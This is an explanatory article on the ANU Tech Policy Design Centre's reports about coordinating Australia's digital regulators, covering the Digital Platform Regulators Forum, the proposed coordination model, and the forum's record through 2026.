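# Cultivating Coordination: the ANU Tech Policy Design Centre's reports on Australia's digital regulators

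## Australia's digital regulators and the 2022 study of who should regulate technology

Several national agencies regulate digital technology in Australia, each under its own laws, and a large social media company may have to deal with four or more of them at once. In 2022 and 2023 the Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC), a research centre at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, published two linked reports on whether this arrangement works and how to improve it. Johanna Weaver, the centre's director and a former chief cyber negotiator for Australia at the United Nations, wrote both with the researcher Sarah O'Connor.

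Weaver and O'Connor (2022), in *Tending the Tech-Ecosystem*, asked whether Australia needed a "super tech regulator", one central body to regulate all digital technology. Nobody they interviewed wanted one. Their second report, *Cultivating Coordination* (2023), focuses on getting the existing bodies to work together. ANU made the Tech Policy Design Centre permanent in February 2024, according to the Australian National University's *ANU invests in national tech policy capability* (2024), but dropped it within a year, according to Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025). It continues as the independent Tech Policy Design Institute, with funding from federal departments and from companies including Apple, Amazon and Atlassian, as Information Age's *Government and tech leaders back new think tank* reported.

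### The four regulators

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 against businesses across the economy. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) enforces the Broadcasting Services Act 1992, the Telecommunications Act 1997 and the Spam Act 2003, mostly against broadcasters, telecommunications companies and firms that send marketing messages.

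The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the Privacy Act 1988 against organisations that handle personal information, and has taken action against Facebook and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. It also oversees freedom of information requests to government. The eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), established in 2015, is the youngest of the four regulators. It enforces the Online Safety Act 2021 against online services, and sometimes the people who post on them, over cyberbullying of children, serious abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent and illegal content.

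These remits overlap. The ACCC and ACMA share oversight of the code that makes digital platforms bargain with news publishers. The ACCC and the OAIC both regulate the Consumer Data Right. eSafety's staff are formally ACMA employees.

### The Digital Platform Regulators Forum

On 11 March 2022 the four agencies announced the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which ACMA (2022) described as a body for greater cooperation and information-sharing. According to DP-REG's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the forum formalised existing arrangements between the agencies.

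DP-REG's original terms of reference are modest. Senior officials meet every two months. The agencies share data and research where the law allows, keep a common contact list, lend each other staff, share training, and may work together on common problems. The chair and the secretariat rotate every six months, and each agency pays its own costs. The scope includes search engines, social media, private messaging and online marketplaces, but not cyber security or cybercrime.

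DP-REG has no decision-making power. It cannot fine companies, give them orders or settle disputes between its four members, and its terms create no binding obligations among those members. Every investigation and penalty still comes from one agency acting under its own statute.

The forum's founding terms gave it no decision-making role, but some of the publicity suggested a more powerful body. The eSafety Commissioner's *Digital regulators unite to help reign in market power of Big Tech* presented the forum as a way to counter the industry's collective influence. In iTnews' *Australian watchdogs create Digital Platform Regulators Forum*, Rod Sims, then chair of the ACCC, said only that it would help to streamline the agencies' approach. The founding terms also tied the forum to the government's Deregulation Agenda, so its bimonthly meetings were supposed to both restrain Big Tech and cut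 red tape. DP-REG later revised the terms, keeping the sentence that denied it any decision-making role word for word but removing the one on deregulation. The revised terms made the agency heads the members, who would meet twice a year, with a steering committee of senior staff below them.

### Bigger proposals

A more ambitious proposal reached Parliament four days after the forum's launch, according to the tabling date in the Parliament of Australia's *Completed inquiries and reports*. Labor members of the House of Representatives Select Committee on Social Media and Online Safety (2022), then in opposition, made the proposal in comments attached to the committee's unanimous report on online harms. They argued that ad hoc contact between regulators was not preventing duplicated and inconsistent policy, and recommended that the government consider a Council of Technology Regulators modelled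 on the Council of Financial Regulators.

That older council is better equipped than DP-REG, though it has no more power in law. The Council of Financial Regulators says it has no legislation behind it and that all formal powers rest with its four members: the Reserve Bank, the prudential regulator APRA, the corporate regulator ASIC, and the Treasury. It has a fixed base at the Reserve Bank, which supplies its secretariat and whose governor chairs it. Under its *CFR Charter* (July 2025), agency heads meet at least four times a year, advise the Treasurer collectively, and may recommend that government give a member new powers.

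The Treasury's seat is the part that matters most for Labor's idea. The Treasury is a policy department, so the council puts people who design financial rules in the same room as people who enforce them. DP-REG has no such member. (When Weaver and O'Connor compare the two bodies they put both down as "regulators only", which for the financial council is a slip, since the Treasury appears in their own list.)

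On 13 April, Microsoft's president Brad Smith asked a privacy conference in Washington what a "Digital Regulatory Commission" would look like, and whether it might serve people better than a legislature amending one law after another. S&P Global (2022) reported that Smith called for such a commission in the United States. But Duball (2022), in *Microsoft's Smith implores US to keep pace in global privacy conversation*, wrote that Smith "entertained the idea", and noted that the example given was Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum is an odd example, because it coordinates existing regulators rather than replacing them. Smith was also addressing an American problem, since Congress had passed no federal privacy law.

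A narrower question was whether particular problems deserve a domain-specific regulator, an agency for one part of technology such as online safety. Australian agencies had already reached different conclusions. In its 2019 inquiry into digital platforms, the ACCC decided against a new agency because it would take years to build skills that existing regulators already had, and because an agency overseeing so few companies might end up serving those companies' interests. In 2021, the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended a new AI Safety Commissioner.

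### How TPDC ran the study

In March 2022, TPDC interviewed 32 heads and senior representatives of regulators, government, industry and civil society for about an hour each. Quotations are attributed only to labels such as "Leading Regulator" or "Industry Executive", without names or employers. Weaver and O'Connor grouped the answers by theme and used fixed terms to show how many interviewees shared a view. "Most" means all but one or two, "a majority" means more than 70%, "many" means 30 to 70%, and "several" means three to six people.

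Twenty-seven organisations took part in the study. Six are regulators: the four in DP-REG, the Human Rights Commission and IP Australia, which runs the patent and trade mark system. The other government participants were Home Affairs, the Treasury, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Productivity Commission. Amazon Web Services, Atlassian, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo! also took part, along with two industry associations. The rest include university centres, think tanks and campaigners such as Reset Australia.

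There were eight questions, ranging from how to define the tech sector to which other regulated industries might offer lessons. The fifth question, the central one, covered the merits and pitfalls of three models (a stand-alone tech regulator, new duties for existing regulators, or a hybrid) and invited alternatives.

TPDC also commissioned overviews of how 14 jurisdictions, including Australia, organise their regulators. None had a super tech regulator. Seven had at least one domain-specific regulator, such as Fiji's Online Safety Commission, and all were widening the mandates of existing agencies. The overviews are a useful survey of what governments were doing in early 2022, but the finding that none had a super tech regulator depends a little on classification. The summary table scores only 12 of the 14 jurisdictions, because it treats the European Union and California as not directly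 comparable. It also counts the Cyberspace Administration of China both as a domain-specific regulator and as a body that coordinates regulation across several domains, though another author might have called it the closest thing to a super tech regulator.

Australia had 18 bodies with some oversight of digital technology, the most of the 12 studied, which partly explains the interest in coordination. Weaver and O'Connor scored the "maturity" of coordinating bodies, giving each one to three points for breadth and another point for each full year it had existed. Australia scored 1, the United Kingdom 3, Japan and South Korea 5 each, and China 20 from two bodies. The score doesn't measure results, so a body could score well by existing for a decade without achieving anything.

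### What the interviewees said

No interviewee supported a single, centralised super tech regulator. The preferred base model was to improve the skills of existing regulators, with more funding, transparency and accountability. Interviewees were divided on whether new powers would require new domain-specific regulators.

The objections to a super tech regulator were mostly practical. Technology is part of everything, so its regulator would become an "everything regulator". It would bring technologists together but lose the competition lawyers and privacy specialists. It would also move the coordination problem without reducing it. For example, the ACCC can now deal with a misleading advertisement that runs both on a social network and in a newspaper. With a super tech regulator, one body would handle the online version and another the printed one, and the two would have to agree on what counts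 as misleading. The coordination objection seems to be the best argument in the interviews, since it applies however well the new body is designed.

Everyone supported upskilling but admitted it would be hard. Many wanted the new skills spread through each agency rather than confined to a specialist division. Several raised the issue of funding, and one industry executive complained of a "uniquely Australian" gap between the underfunded OAIC and the comparatively well-funded eSafety. Nobody advocated prescriptive rules. The favoured approach was for government to define the outcome it wants and let companies work out how to reach it, though one senior regulator thought more prescriptive rules might become feasible as regulators gained experience.

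Interviewees disagreed over creating new bodies, but all accepted that emerging technologies might require new regulatory powers. They most often named data governance, online safety and cyber security as fields where traditional powers fall short, and several mentioned autonomous vehicles or particular uses of artificial intelligence. Some wanted existing regulators to control a technology's impact and new specialists to control its design, but most of the others rejected this distinction. One leading regulator called eSafety a highly effective model for specific risks, and another said the digital identity role did not fit naturally within any existing agency.

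The headline finding is therefore narrower than it sounds. The fifth question was about a "stand-alone" regulator, which could be a small agency covering a single field, but the interviewees unanimously rejected the largest possible version of the idea.

Interviewees also wanted better coordination, between regulators and policy departments as much as among regulators. Weaver and O'Connor report that interviewees welcomed DP-REG but that most saw it as a first step, given its narrow scope, four members and lack of policy agencies, budget and standing secretariat. They define "most" as all but one or two of the 32 interviewees, but that many can hardly have had a view on DP-REG. About two thirds of the interviews were over when the agencies announced it, although some regulators had mentioned it in advance.

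A case study by Jensen Sass, an ANU academic, gives better evidence than the interviews on how coordination can fail. When the United States began regulating biotechnology, officials considered a new super regulator but decided to coordinate existing agencies instead. Under the 1984 draft framework, those agencies applied the same guidelines inconsistently. Companies looked for the easiest route to approval, and one agency would approve what another had refused. The final 1986 version dealt with this by naming a lead agency wherever a product fell under more than one, a provision with no equivalent in DP-REG's terms.

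### The provisional model

Based on this, TPDC drew up a provisional model with seven bodies. A cabinet committee under the Prime Minister would set priorities. Below it, a council of agency and department heads would meet quarterly under a full-time independent chair. The council would have one board for policymakers and another for regulators, and the regulators' board could develop from DP-REG. An expert forum would give industry, civil society and consumers 25 regular seats, an advisory panel would supply specialists on request, and a secretariat would support the other bodies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin said of the model that "it's complicated", but defended the complexity. TPDC simplified the design in the 2023 report.

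Only the cabinet committee could make decisions. The other bodies would advise and coordinate, and regulators would keep their independence and existing powers. But Weaver and O'Connor allowed for the model to move over time from "regulatory coordination" to "regulatory consolidation" if better coordination did not lead to better regulation. This fallback is close to the option that no interviewee supported, and they set no deadline or test for judging whether coordination had worked.

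### The sample and the sponsor

Weaver and O'Connor call their interviews representative but not exhaustive, and don't explain how they chose the organisations. Neither ASIC nor APRA took part, although the financial council was one of the study's two main models and its other case study covers ASIC's conduct in the 2008 financial crisis. That case study was written by an author from Accenture, which was also interviewed. The communications department, which handles policy for ACMA and eSafety, did not take part, and neither did the Attorney-General's Department, which handles privacy policy. Meta, Apple and dedicated consumer organisations are also missing. Four organisations gave more than one interview. If the other 23 gave one each, those four gave nine of the 32 interviews.

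Microsoft was one of the four. It also sponsored the 2022 report and funded the 2023 report together with ANU. The first report lists Belinda Dennett as a peer reviewer without naming an employer, but the Australian National University's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model* (2022) identifies Dennett as Microsoft's Director of Corporate Affairs. Dennett then sat on the launch panel. TPDC states that it has full independence over its research and complete editorial discretion over its reports. The main finding does not look like something a sponsor ordered, since it came a month after Smith had publicly floated a digital commission. A reader who suspects influence would have most reason to examine the findings that would best suit a large technology company, which are the outcome-based rules, the "non-adversarial" forums and the permanent seats for industry. These findings do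 not prove influence, because regulators in the sample also liked much of this.

All 32 insiders rejected a super tech regulator, but most had an interest in doing so. It would take staff and powers from the agencies in the sample, and companies would face a single, better-informed opponent. Sims, by then the former ACCC chair, made a related point to InnovationAus at the launch, saying that an industry that insists on being different invites regulation made specially for it. The agreement of campaigners and academics, who had less to lose, carries some weight. The 32 insiders' agreement in one month shows that the idea had no visible backers among the people who would have to build it or live under it, but it cannot show that such a regulator would work badly, since nobody in the study had ever seen one.

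Self-interest explains the split over domain-specific regulators much less well. The same agencies and companies had similar interests at stake but gave different answers. Most thought the answer would depend on the power in question and on whether an existing regulator was a natural fit for it.

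## The 2023 report and its coordination model

The Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC) published *Cultivating Coordination* on 21 February 2023, according to its *Submission to Digital Platforms* (2023). The 2022 study had found no support for a super tech regulator, so the second report keeps the existing regulators and considers how they, the policy departments and ministers could plan together. Weaver and O'Connor recommend seven bodies and services to help them do so. None is meant to have power over an existing agency, which makes the model easy to accept but gives it few ways to settle disputes.

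### Silos, duplication and gaps

Weaver and O'Connor blame poor coordination for three faults in Australian tech policy: siloed development, duplicated processes and persistent legal gaps. They give an example of each.

The report's example of siloed policy is the Assistance and Access Act 2018, under which police and security agencies can require technology companies to help them access encrypted communications. The report argues that the Act addressed a security problem but inadvertently hurt Australian businesses and undermined human rights, citing submissions to Parliament from an industry association and the OAIC. The harm may be real, but "inadvertently" is doubtful, because companies and privacy advocates made these objections loudly before the bill passed. Legislating despite known objections is a different problem from failing to consult.

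Cultivating Coordination cites the Privacy Act as an example of duplication. During a multi-year review of the whole Act, the government also proposed an online privacy code and new penalties for breaches. The complaint is fair, but the Attorney-General's Department ran both the review and the consultation on the online code. A committee that coordinates different departments would not obviously stop one department from duplicating its own work.

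*Cultivating Coordination* uses facial recognition as its example of a legal gap, relying on work by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Gaps have the weakest link to coordination. In August 2023, a Senate committee asked DP-REG's members which agency protects people from paying for subscriptions they don't use, and the members couldn't name one. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The way forward*, ACMA's deputy chair, Creina Chapman, told the committee that no regulator was missing: "If there is a gap, it is a legal gap." Better coordination might help officials notice such a gap sooner, but only Parliament can close it.

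Weaver and O'Connor list 11 existing Australian bodies that coordinate some part of tech policy, and object that nearly all of them cover a single theme, such as data, skills or national security. They welcome DP-REG as an exception because it covers competition, consumer protection, privacy and online safety together, though only for digital platforms.

Cabinet covers everything. In *The art of executing effective technology policy*, David Masters called it the ultimate backstop, but argued that the right people need to be involved well before a matter reaches its agenda. Masters, who is head of global policy at the software company Atlassian, later peer-reviewed the 2023 report.

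### The consultation

TPDC took the provisional model from the 2022 report to stakeholders and asked how to simplify it, which bodies to add or remove, who should sit on each body, where to house the secretariat, and what makes an effective regulator. TPDC mostly took the model for granted in these questions, so stakeholders who thought coordination was the wrong remedy could say so only in response to the last one, which also covered the best structure.

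Weaver and O'Connor list 52 organisations. By a rough count, 27 are companies or industry associations, including Google, Microsoft, Optus, the supermarket chain Woolworths and the cattle-tracking firm mOOvement. Fifteen are public bodies or forums of public bodies, including seven federal departments, and four are universities. Only two are digital rights groups, Digital Rights Watch and Electronic Frontiers Australia. The list includes no dedicated consumer organisation, and it omits Reset Australia and the Human Rights Commission, which both took part in the first study.

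ASIC, APRA, the Attorney-General's Department and the communications department took part in the 2023 report, filling some of the gaps in the 2022 sample. TPDC also held consultations with partner organisations in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Singapore.

A count of organisations is a crude guide to influence, and Weaver and O'Connor report almost nothing of what the organisations said. As an exception, they note in a footnote that people often mentioned two bodies from the Rudd government's 2009 National Enabling Technologies Strategy, a stakeholder advisory council and a policy section. Neither still exists, and it would have been useful to know why, since the new model would do some of the same work.

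### The seven elements

Four of the seven elements are bodies with a chair and members. In the table, a "secretary" is the public servant who heads a department, and PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

| Body | Chair | Members | Meets | Mandate | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Policy Ministerial Coordination Meeting | Prime Minister | Ministers on Cabinet's national security and expenditure committees, the industry and science minister, and others with proposals on the agenda | Monthly, or as needed before Cabinet meetings | Set priorities, check that proposals fit together, settle who will implement them | Cabinet and its committees still approve proposals |
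| Tech Policy Council | Secretary of PM&C | Department secretaries, DP-REG's members and the Office's chair | Quarterly | Harmonise new proposals, evaluate them once implemented, approve the Office's workplan and budget | No role in enforcement |
| Tech Regulators Forum | Longest-serving agency head | ACCC, ACMA, OAIC, eSafety, ASIC and APRA, with the Reserve Bank and Treasury attending when an item affects them | Quarterly | Coordinate implementation and enforcement, align reporting requirements, coordinate international work | No power to direct its members |
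| Tech Policy Coordination Office | Full-time chair at deputy secretary level | Small core staff, plus a secondee from each Council member | Permanent office | Support the other bodies, advise agencies on request, watch for emerging issues, act as government's front door on tech policy | Refers enquiries to the department responsible |

The Tech Regulators Forum would grow out of DP-REG, adding the two financial regulators and covering technology generally, not just platforms. It could also invite the government's cyber and infrastructure security regulator, whereas DP-REG's scope excludes cyber security. Weaver and O'Connor present the Forum as an answer to poor coordination among state as well as federal regulators, but no state regulator would be a member.

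The other three elements are services that the Office would run. The Policy Register would be a public website listing every active federal tech policy proposal, with its aim, consultation dates and a contact person. An official who entered a new proposal would get an alert if another consultation was due at the same time or another live proposal dealt with a similar subject. Outsiders could subscribe to updates by topic. IP Australia already runs a register like this for intellectual property, so the Policy Register is the easiest part of the model to imagine working.

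Policy Forums would be open public meetings on particular subjects, where government, companies, academics and civil society could talk in addition to the usual consultations. The Office could pay a capped number of daily allowances to people from academia and non-government organisations, but none to public servants or the tech sector. This is a small and sensible measure, given how few of these groups took part in the consultation. Volunteer groups often can't send someone to every meeting the way a large company can.

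The Expert Directory would list Australian and foreign specialists whom agencies could hire for advice. Anyone could put themselves forward, with evidence of their credentials, and those listed would serve in a personal capacity. Agencies could still find experts elsewhere. The Office would publish a report on each use of the directory, so that people could see who was advising government.

### What changed from the provisional model

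The 2023 model is weaker at the top than the 2022 one. It replaces the decision-making cabinet committee with a meeting of ministers that prepares proposals for Cabinet. The secretary of PM&C, rather than an independent chair, leads the council, and the full-time chair runs only the Office.

Weaver and O'Connor also dropped the separate board for policymakers and turned the regulators' board into the Tech Regulators Forum. They replaced the expert forum with the open Policy Forums, so industry lost its reserved seats, but so did consumers. They turned the standing advisory panel into a directory and made the register, previously one of the secretariat's tasks, a separate element of the model.

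The 2023 report also drops the suggestion that coordination might one day give way to "regulatory consolidation". Its stated goal is now for tech policy to become part of ordinary policy, at which point the special coordination arrangements would presumably no longer be needed.

### Three reforms, before and after

The report's main example is a set of reforms to privacy, cyber security and digital identity, all expected in 2023. Weaver said in ANU's announcement of the report that each had its own minister, department and approval process. The Attorney-General's Department handled privacy, Home Affairs handled cyber security, and digital identity belonged to the Finance portfolio. But the three areas depend on each other. Keeping personal information private requires protecting it from theft, and a digital identity system needs both good security and strong privacy rules.

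Suppose the cyber security team wants companies to keep certain identity records for longer so that investigators can trace an attack, while the privacy team wants companies to delete the same records sooner. Under the existing process, each team could consult on its own proposal, take it through its own committee of senior officials and send it to a different Cabinet committee. The digital identity team might then have to build a system around two conflicting rules. Whether anyone notices the conflict before then depends on which officials happen to talk to each other.

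Weaver and O'Connor do not work through this example, but their design implies a sequence. The three teams would enter their proposals in the Policy Register, which would flag the overlap. Staff in the Office could bring the teams together and perhaps set up a Policy Forum on identity data. Regulators could use the Forum or the Council to say whether they could enforce the combined rules. The Council would try to reconcile the drafts, and the ministers would meet under the Prime Minister to deal with any remaining differences. Finally, PM&C would schedule the related proposals for the same meeting of Cabinet or one of its committees.

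The last step is only an administrative rule, but it may be the most useful thing in the report. Ministers who have to approve all three reforms on one day are much more likely to notice that two of them conflict. PM&C could adopt the scheduling rule and the register immediately, without a Council or an Office, and would probably get a good part of the benefit in this case.

### When members disagree

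The model gives ministers a way to settle conflicts, since the Prime Minister chairs their meeting and Cabinet decides. Departments have a partial way, because the secretary of PM&C chairs the Council and can pass a dispute up to ministers. Regulators have nothing comparable. If eSafety wanted a messaging service to scan for illegal images and the OAIC thought the scanning breached privacy law, they could discuss the dispute at the Tech Regulators Forum, but the Forum has no vote, no lead agency and no rule for deciding whose concern comes first. The biotechnology case study in Weaver and O'Connor's first report included a lead-agency rule, but they did not adopt it.

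This is odd, because the British forum that served as a precedent has a clause on disagreement. Weaver and O'Connor took the forum's budget rules almost word for word, along with much of its description of the senior staff who represent each member. But they left out a duty that the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gives those staff, which is to act as a point of resolution for differences of opinion. The British clause is weak, though, because the forum can't compel a member to do anything.

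Weaver and O'Connor keep enforcement out of the Council's mandate to protect regulatory independence, so that department heads, who answer to ministers, have no say in whether a regulator pursues a particular company. That is a good reason. The British government rejected a digital authority with power over regulators on similar grounds, although Diker Vanberg (2023), in *Coordinating digital regulation in the UK*, called its reasoning a misconception. Independence explains why ministers and departments should not settle the regulators' disputes, but not why the regulators couldn't agree among themselves, in advance, on who leads when their laws overlap.

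One of the report's annexes also contradicts its central promise that the model changes nobody's mandate. In a table comparing the model with foreign bodies, Weaver and O'Connor mark both the Council and the Office as having authority to set the policy agenda, which they define as the power to instruct departments to carry out a body's directions. That would be a large new power for a small office. The most likely explanation is a carelessly completed table, since the rest of the report describes only advice and coordination, but a government would have to settle the point before adopting the model.

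### Who pays

Weaver and O'Connor call the model "largely cost-neutral". The only new money would pay for the Office's chair. PM&C would absorb the core staff, each Council member would lend one person for two years at its own expense, and the members would split the Office's operating budget equally unless they all agreed otherwise.

"Cost-neutral" here means that the government would not need much new money. Agencies would still have to pay, and a flat charge is hardest on the smallest. The Department of Defence can easily lend someone for two years, but the OAIC, which one industry executive in the first study described as underfunded, would lose someone who might otherwise investigate privacy complaints. Changing the equal split requires unanimity, so a single large department could block a fairer one.

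The burden is hard to estimate because Weaver and O'Connor give no figure for the Office's budget, leave the Council's size to be confirmed, and don't say whether DP-REG's agencies would count as one Council member or four. The British forum offers a rough guide. In 2022–23 the UK's privacy regulator paid £81,754 towards the forum's equally split budget and also supplied three secondees, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. An Australian agency's cash share might well be smaller, because more members would divide the bill, so the secondee would probably cost it more.

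Australia's Council of Financial Regulators was a better precedent, because the Reserve Bank pays for the chair and secretariat, and the other members pay only for taking part. If PM&C paid for the whole Office in the same way, the small regulators would be better off, but Weaver and O'Connor could no longer say the model needs almost no new money.

The estimate also leaves out senior people's time. A monthly meeting would need the Prime Minister and about a dozen ministers, most of whom already meet in Cabinet and its committees. This meeting may well be the first part of the model to lapse.

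### Measuring success

The key measure of success is that Australia becomes known internationally for a coordinated tech-ecosystem in which "people, technology, and the planet thrive". A government that failed this test could probably always deny it.

The measures for individual bodies are only a little more specific. Weaver and O'Connor give the ministers, the Council, the Forum and the Office nearly the same aim, which is tech policy that addresses harm while encouraging growth and investment. None of the measures has a baseline, a target or a date. The model has the Council evaluate new policies after implementation but doesn't assign anyone to evaluate the Council.

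The report itself offered better measures. Officials could use the register to compare how often consultations on related topics overlapped from year to year, and the Forum could count the reporting requirements that its members had merged. Either figure could show a lack of progress on coordination, although a good result would not prove that regulation had improved.

### The case against a tech czar

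Weaver and O'Connor write that coordination is "not a panacea" and describe their model as a stepping stone. Weaver argued more directly against centralising in a launch-day article in InnovationAus, *Catalysing a new era of an Australian tech policy*. Weaver wrote that expertise on privacy or cyber security rightly sits in different portfolios, and that a "tech czar" would only create two new silos, "tech" and "the rest".

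The model also needs a boundary, since somebody has to decide which proposals count as tech policy and belong in the register. But mistakes about that boundary would do much less harm. Wrongly listing a proposal adds a redundant entry to a website, while a law that wrongly assigns a problem to a central regulator could lead to years of argument over jurisdiction.

Masters supported the provisional model but proposed adding two central offices, one with expertise in regulating technology and the other in developing it. In the 2023 model, a single Office would have to serve both regulation and development, and Weaver and O'Connor don't discuss what it should do when the two aims conflict.

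The Senate committee that heard from Chapman took a middle position. In November 2023 it doubted that better-skilled regulators alone would close the gaps, and recommended a coordination body for digital platforms that would not interfere with the four DP-REG agencies' daily functions. The Parliament of Australia chapter also records support for TPDC's model from BSA, a software industry group that wanted more industry involvement in policy, and auDA, which runs Australia's .au domain names and liked the fact that no mandates would change. iTnews' *Gov to stick to current plan on regulating 'big tech'* reported that the government was unlikely to act on the committee's recommendation.

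A later parliamentary inquiry proposed a more centralised model. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* includes a Digital Affairs Ministry with overarching responsibility for coordinating regulation, which is close to what Weaver had warned against. In July 2026, the government planned a new central office, but only for AI. GRACosway (2026), a public affairs firm, reported that this Office of AI would sit in PM&C, the department that Weaver and O'Connor had favoured for their own proposed office.

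## The regulators' forum in practice, 2022 to 2026

By mid-2026 the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) still had only its four founding members, the ACCC, ACMA, eSafety and the OAIC, which signed its memorandum of understanding that year. Weaver and O'Connor had wanted it to grow into a Tech Regulators Forum that included the financial regulators ASIC and APRA. The table compares the forum they recommended with the existing one, as DP-REG's terms of reference describe it.

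| | Tech Regulators Forum, as recommended | DP-REG |
|---|---|---|
| Members | DP-REG's four, plus ASIC and APRA | The original four |
| Subject | Technology generally | Digital platforms, excluding cyber security and cybercrime |
| Chair | Longest-serving agency head | Rotates |
| Agency heads meet | Quarterly | Twice a year |
| Staff | The Tech Policy Coordination Office | A secretariat that supports the chair |
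| Money | Members split the Office's operating budget | Each member pays its own costs |
| Link to policymakers | Members also sit on the Tech Policy Council | Officials may attend by invitation |
| Power over members | None | None |

The four members could add ASIC and APRA without a new law, because they can invite another regulator if they all agree. The absence of a financial regulator probably matters most for scams. DP-REG describes a planned scheme in which one complaints authority would handle scam disputes involving banks, digital platforms and telecommunications companies, but no bank regulator belongs to the forum.

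DP-REG also has no permanent host agency. Melanie Drayton, an acting deputy commissioner at the OAIC, signed its 2023–24 report as chair, and Nerida O'Loughlin, ACMA's chair, signed the next one. Enquiries went to eSafety in 2024 and to ACMA in 2025. Rotation shares the work fairly, but the forum probably loses some experience each time the chair changes.

### Four working papers

In 2023–24 the forum's priorities were algorithms, the transparency of digital platforms, generative AI and closer collaboration. Its priorities for 2024–26 were regulatory skills, information sharing, regulatory development, outside engagement, and the risks and benefits of technology, including AI models. Almost anything the four agencies did together would fit under one of these headings.

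The working papers are the forum's most substantial public work. DP-REG published the first two on 23 November 2023, when it launched its website (OAIC, 2023). The first summarises research on the harms that common types of algorithms can do to users and society, and was meant to improve members' understanding of the algorithms they deal with. The second explains large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and considers how they affect each regulator's role.

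The third paper, from August 2024, covers multimodal foundation models, which can work with images, sound and video as well as text. In its summary, DP-REG concludes that these models raise issues for all four members and will make enforcement harder. A deepfake, for example, can raise online safety, privacy, misinformation and consumer protection issues at once. Companies that use the models must still obey existing laws "where frameworks apply", and some must also follow online safety codes and standards registered in 2023–24.

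That qualification makes clear to companies that a new technology doesn't exempt them from old laws, but it leaves open whether any law covers a particular deepfake harm. The summary also doesn't specify which agency should act first when all four have an interest.

The fourth paper, DP-REG's *Examination of technology* (2025), covers virtual reality headsets and other immersive technologies, whose sensors can record a user's eye movements, facial expressions and heartbeat. The OAIC is concerned about the collection of this data. The ACCC worries about scams, manipulation and the dominance of a few large suppliers, ACMA about gambling and disinformation, and eSafety about abuse that feels more real and leaves less trace. AI could add to these harms, for instance by generating lifelike intimate experiences without the consent of the people shown. The regulators again conclude that existing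 laws, where they apply, can address the harms, and that reforms under consideration could strengthen those laws.

Dana Cramer, a doctoral researcher in Toronto, thinks forums like DP-REG spend too much effort on technologies, particularly AI. Cramer's *Collaborative Oversight*, a comparative essay on the forums of five countries, argues that regulators should study the companies they already oversee and how those companies make money. Cramer sees AI as having many parts, and thinks each regulator can deal with those in its own field. The criticism is partly right, since the third and fourth papers reach much the same conclusion about different products. But a regulator working alone on deepfakes would see only its own part of the problem, and a shared paper is an easy way to show it the rest.

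Other officials have made some use of the papers. According to a joint statement by DP-REG's members, the ACCC drew on them when it examined how generative AI might affect competition. The multimodal paper informed the forum's October 2024 submission on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Both uses led to further documents, but it is harder to find an enforcement decision that the papers changed.

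DP-REG's 2026 work program is more practical and lists no fifth paper. The members planned to explore joint action on urgent issues, publish a memorandum of understanding, and look for gaps in how consumers and small businesses can pursue disputes with platforms. They repeated the commitment on disputes in a joint statement on 7 May, recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum issued joint statement on internal dispute resolution standards*. The ACCC recommended an independent ombudsman for such disputes in 2019, and seven years later the forum was still gathering information about the gaps. DP-REG can't create an ombudsman, so it is mostly not to blame for the delay.

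### Calls for a stronger body

The Tech Policy Design Centre (TPDC) sent a short letter to the Treasury on 15 February 2023, six days before publishing the second report. The Treasury was consulting on the ACCC's proposals for new competition and consumer rules for digital platforms. In the letter, the TPDC summarised its 2022 findings and recommended its forthcoming coordination model.

The government later moved in a similar direction, towards giving new powers to an existing regulator. It supported the ACCC's proposals, and from December 2024 the Treasury consulted on a digital competition regime that the ACCC would run. But the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025) describes this as a response to the ACCC's own recommendations, so there is no good reason to credit TPDC with it.

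TPDC's influence is easier to see in the Senate committee's November 2023 report, which set out the top three layers of TPDC's model and then recommended a coordination body of its own. The committee found that the existing laws and regulators were "fragmented" and that some agencies were pursuing competing priorities.

At a hearing that August, Senator Shoebridge suggested to DP-REG's members that they had come together because no agency was in charge. Elizabeth Hampton, a deputy commissioner at the OAIC, disagreed. According to the Parliament of Australia, she said that each regulator brings a different lens and that coordinating them produces a good outcome. Different perspectives help regulators understand a problem, but they help less when someone has to decide what to do about it.

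Rupert Taylor-Price, the chief executive of the cloud company Vault Cloud, told the committee that an airline passenger can rely on the aviation regulator, but a person harmed by a platform's algorithm has no obvious place to go. DP-REG's report for 2023–24 describes the forum as a "single point of entry" for government agencies, companies and civil society groups, but DP-REG does not offer the same service to individual users.

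Two government senators, Jess Walsh and Jana Stewart, rejected the proposed body. In the Parliament of Australia's *Government Senators' additional comments*, they wrote that DP-REG was already coordinating the regulators, that it was unclear what another body would add, and that the regulators' legal independence might be hard to protect. Party politics may have played a part, since iTnews reported that Liberal and National senators held a majority on the committee. The point about DP-REG is weak, because regular meetings don't resolve the complaint that nobody is in charge. The worry about independence is more serious. The committee promised to leave the agencies' daily work alone, but it also wanted the new body to develop a regulatory framework for platforms' algorithms, which goes well beyond coordination.

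In June 2025 the ACCC made a more modest request. It recommended that the government endorse DP-REG as a permanent forum, with adequate resources for at least five years, to monitor issues that cross the members' fields, carry out joint research and reduce the burden on companies. The government would also review the forum's scope and membership, which could allow ASIC and APRA to join, although the recommendation names no candidates. The ACCC belongs to the forum, so it was not a neutral judge of whether to fund it. In the same report, it argued that current laws are inadequate and reform is urgent, so it was not presenting coordination as a substitute for legislation.

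The four members backed the recommendation on 27 June, as MLex's *Australia's digital-platform forum endorses permanent role* (2025) reported, but they did not repeat the request for resources in their statement. The law firm JWS (2025) called the recommendation critical because so many new digital laws were likely to overlap. It suggested that regulators go beyond sharing general information and also coordinate the guidance they issue. That would be more useful to companies, which have to follow the guidance even when regulators have not coordinated it.

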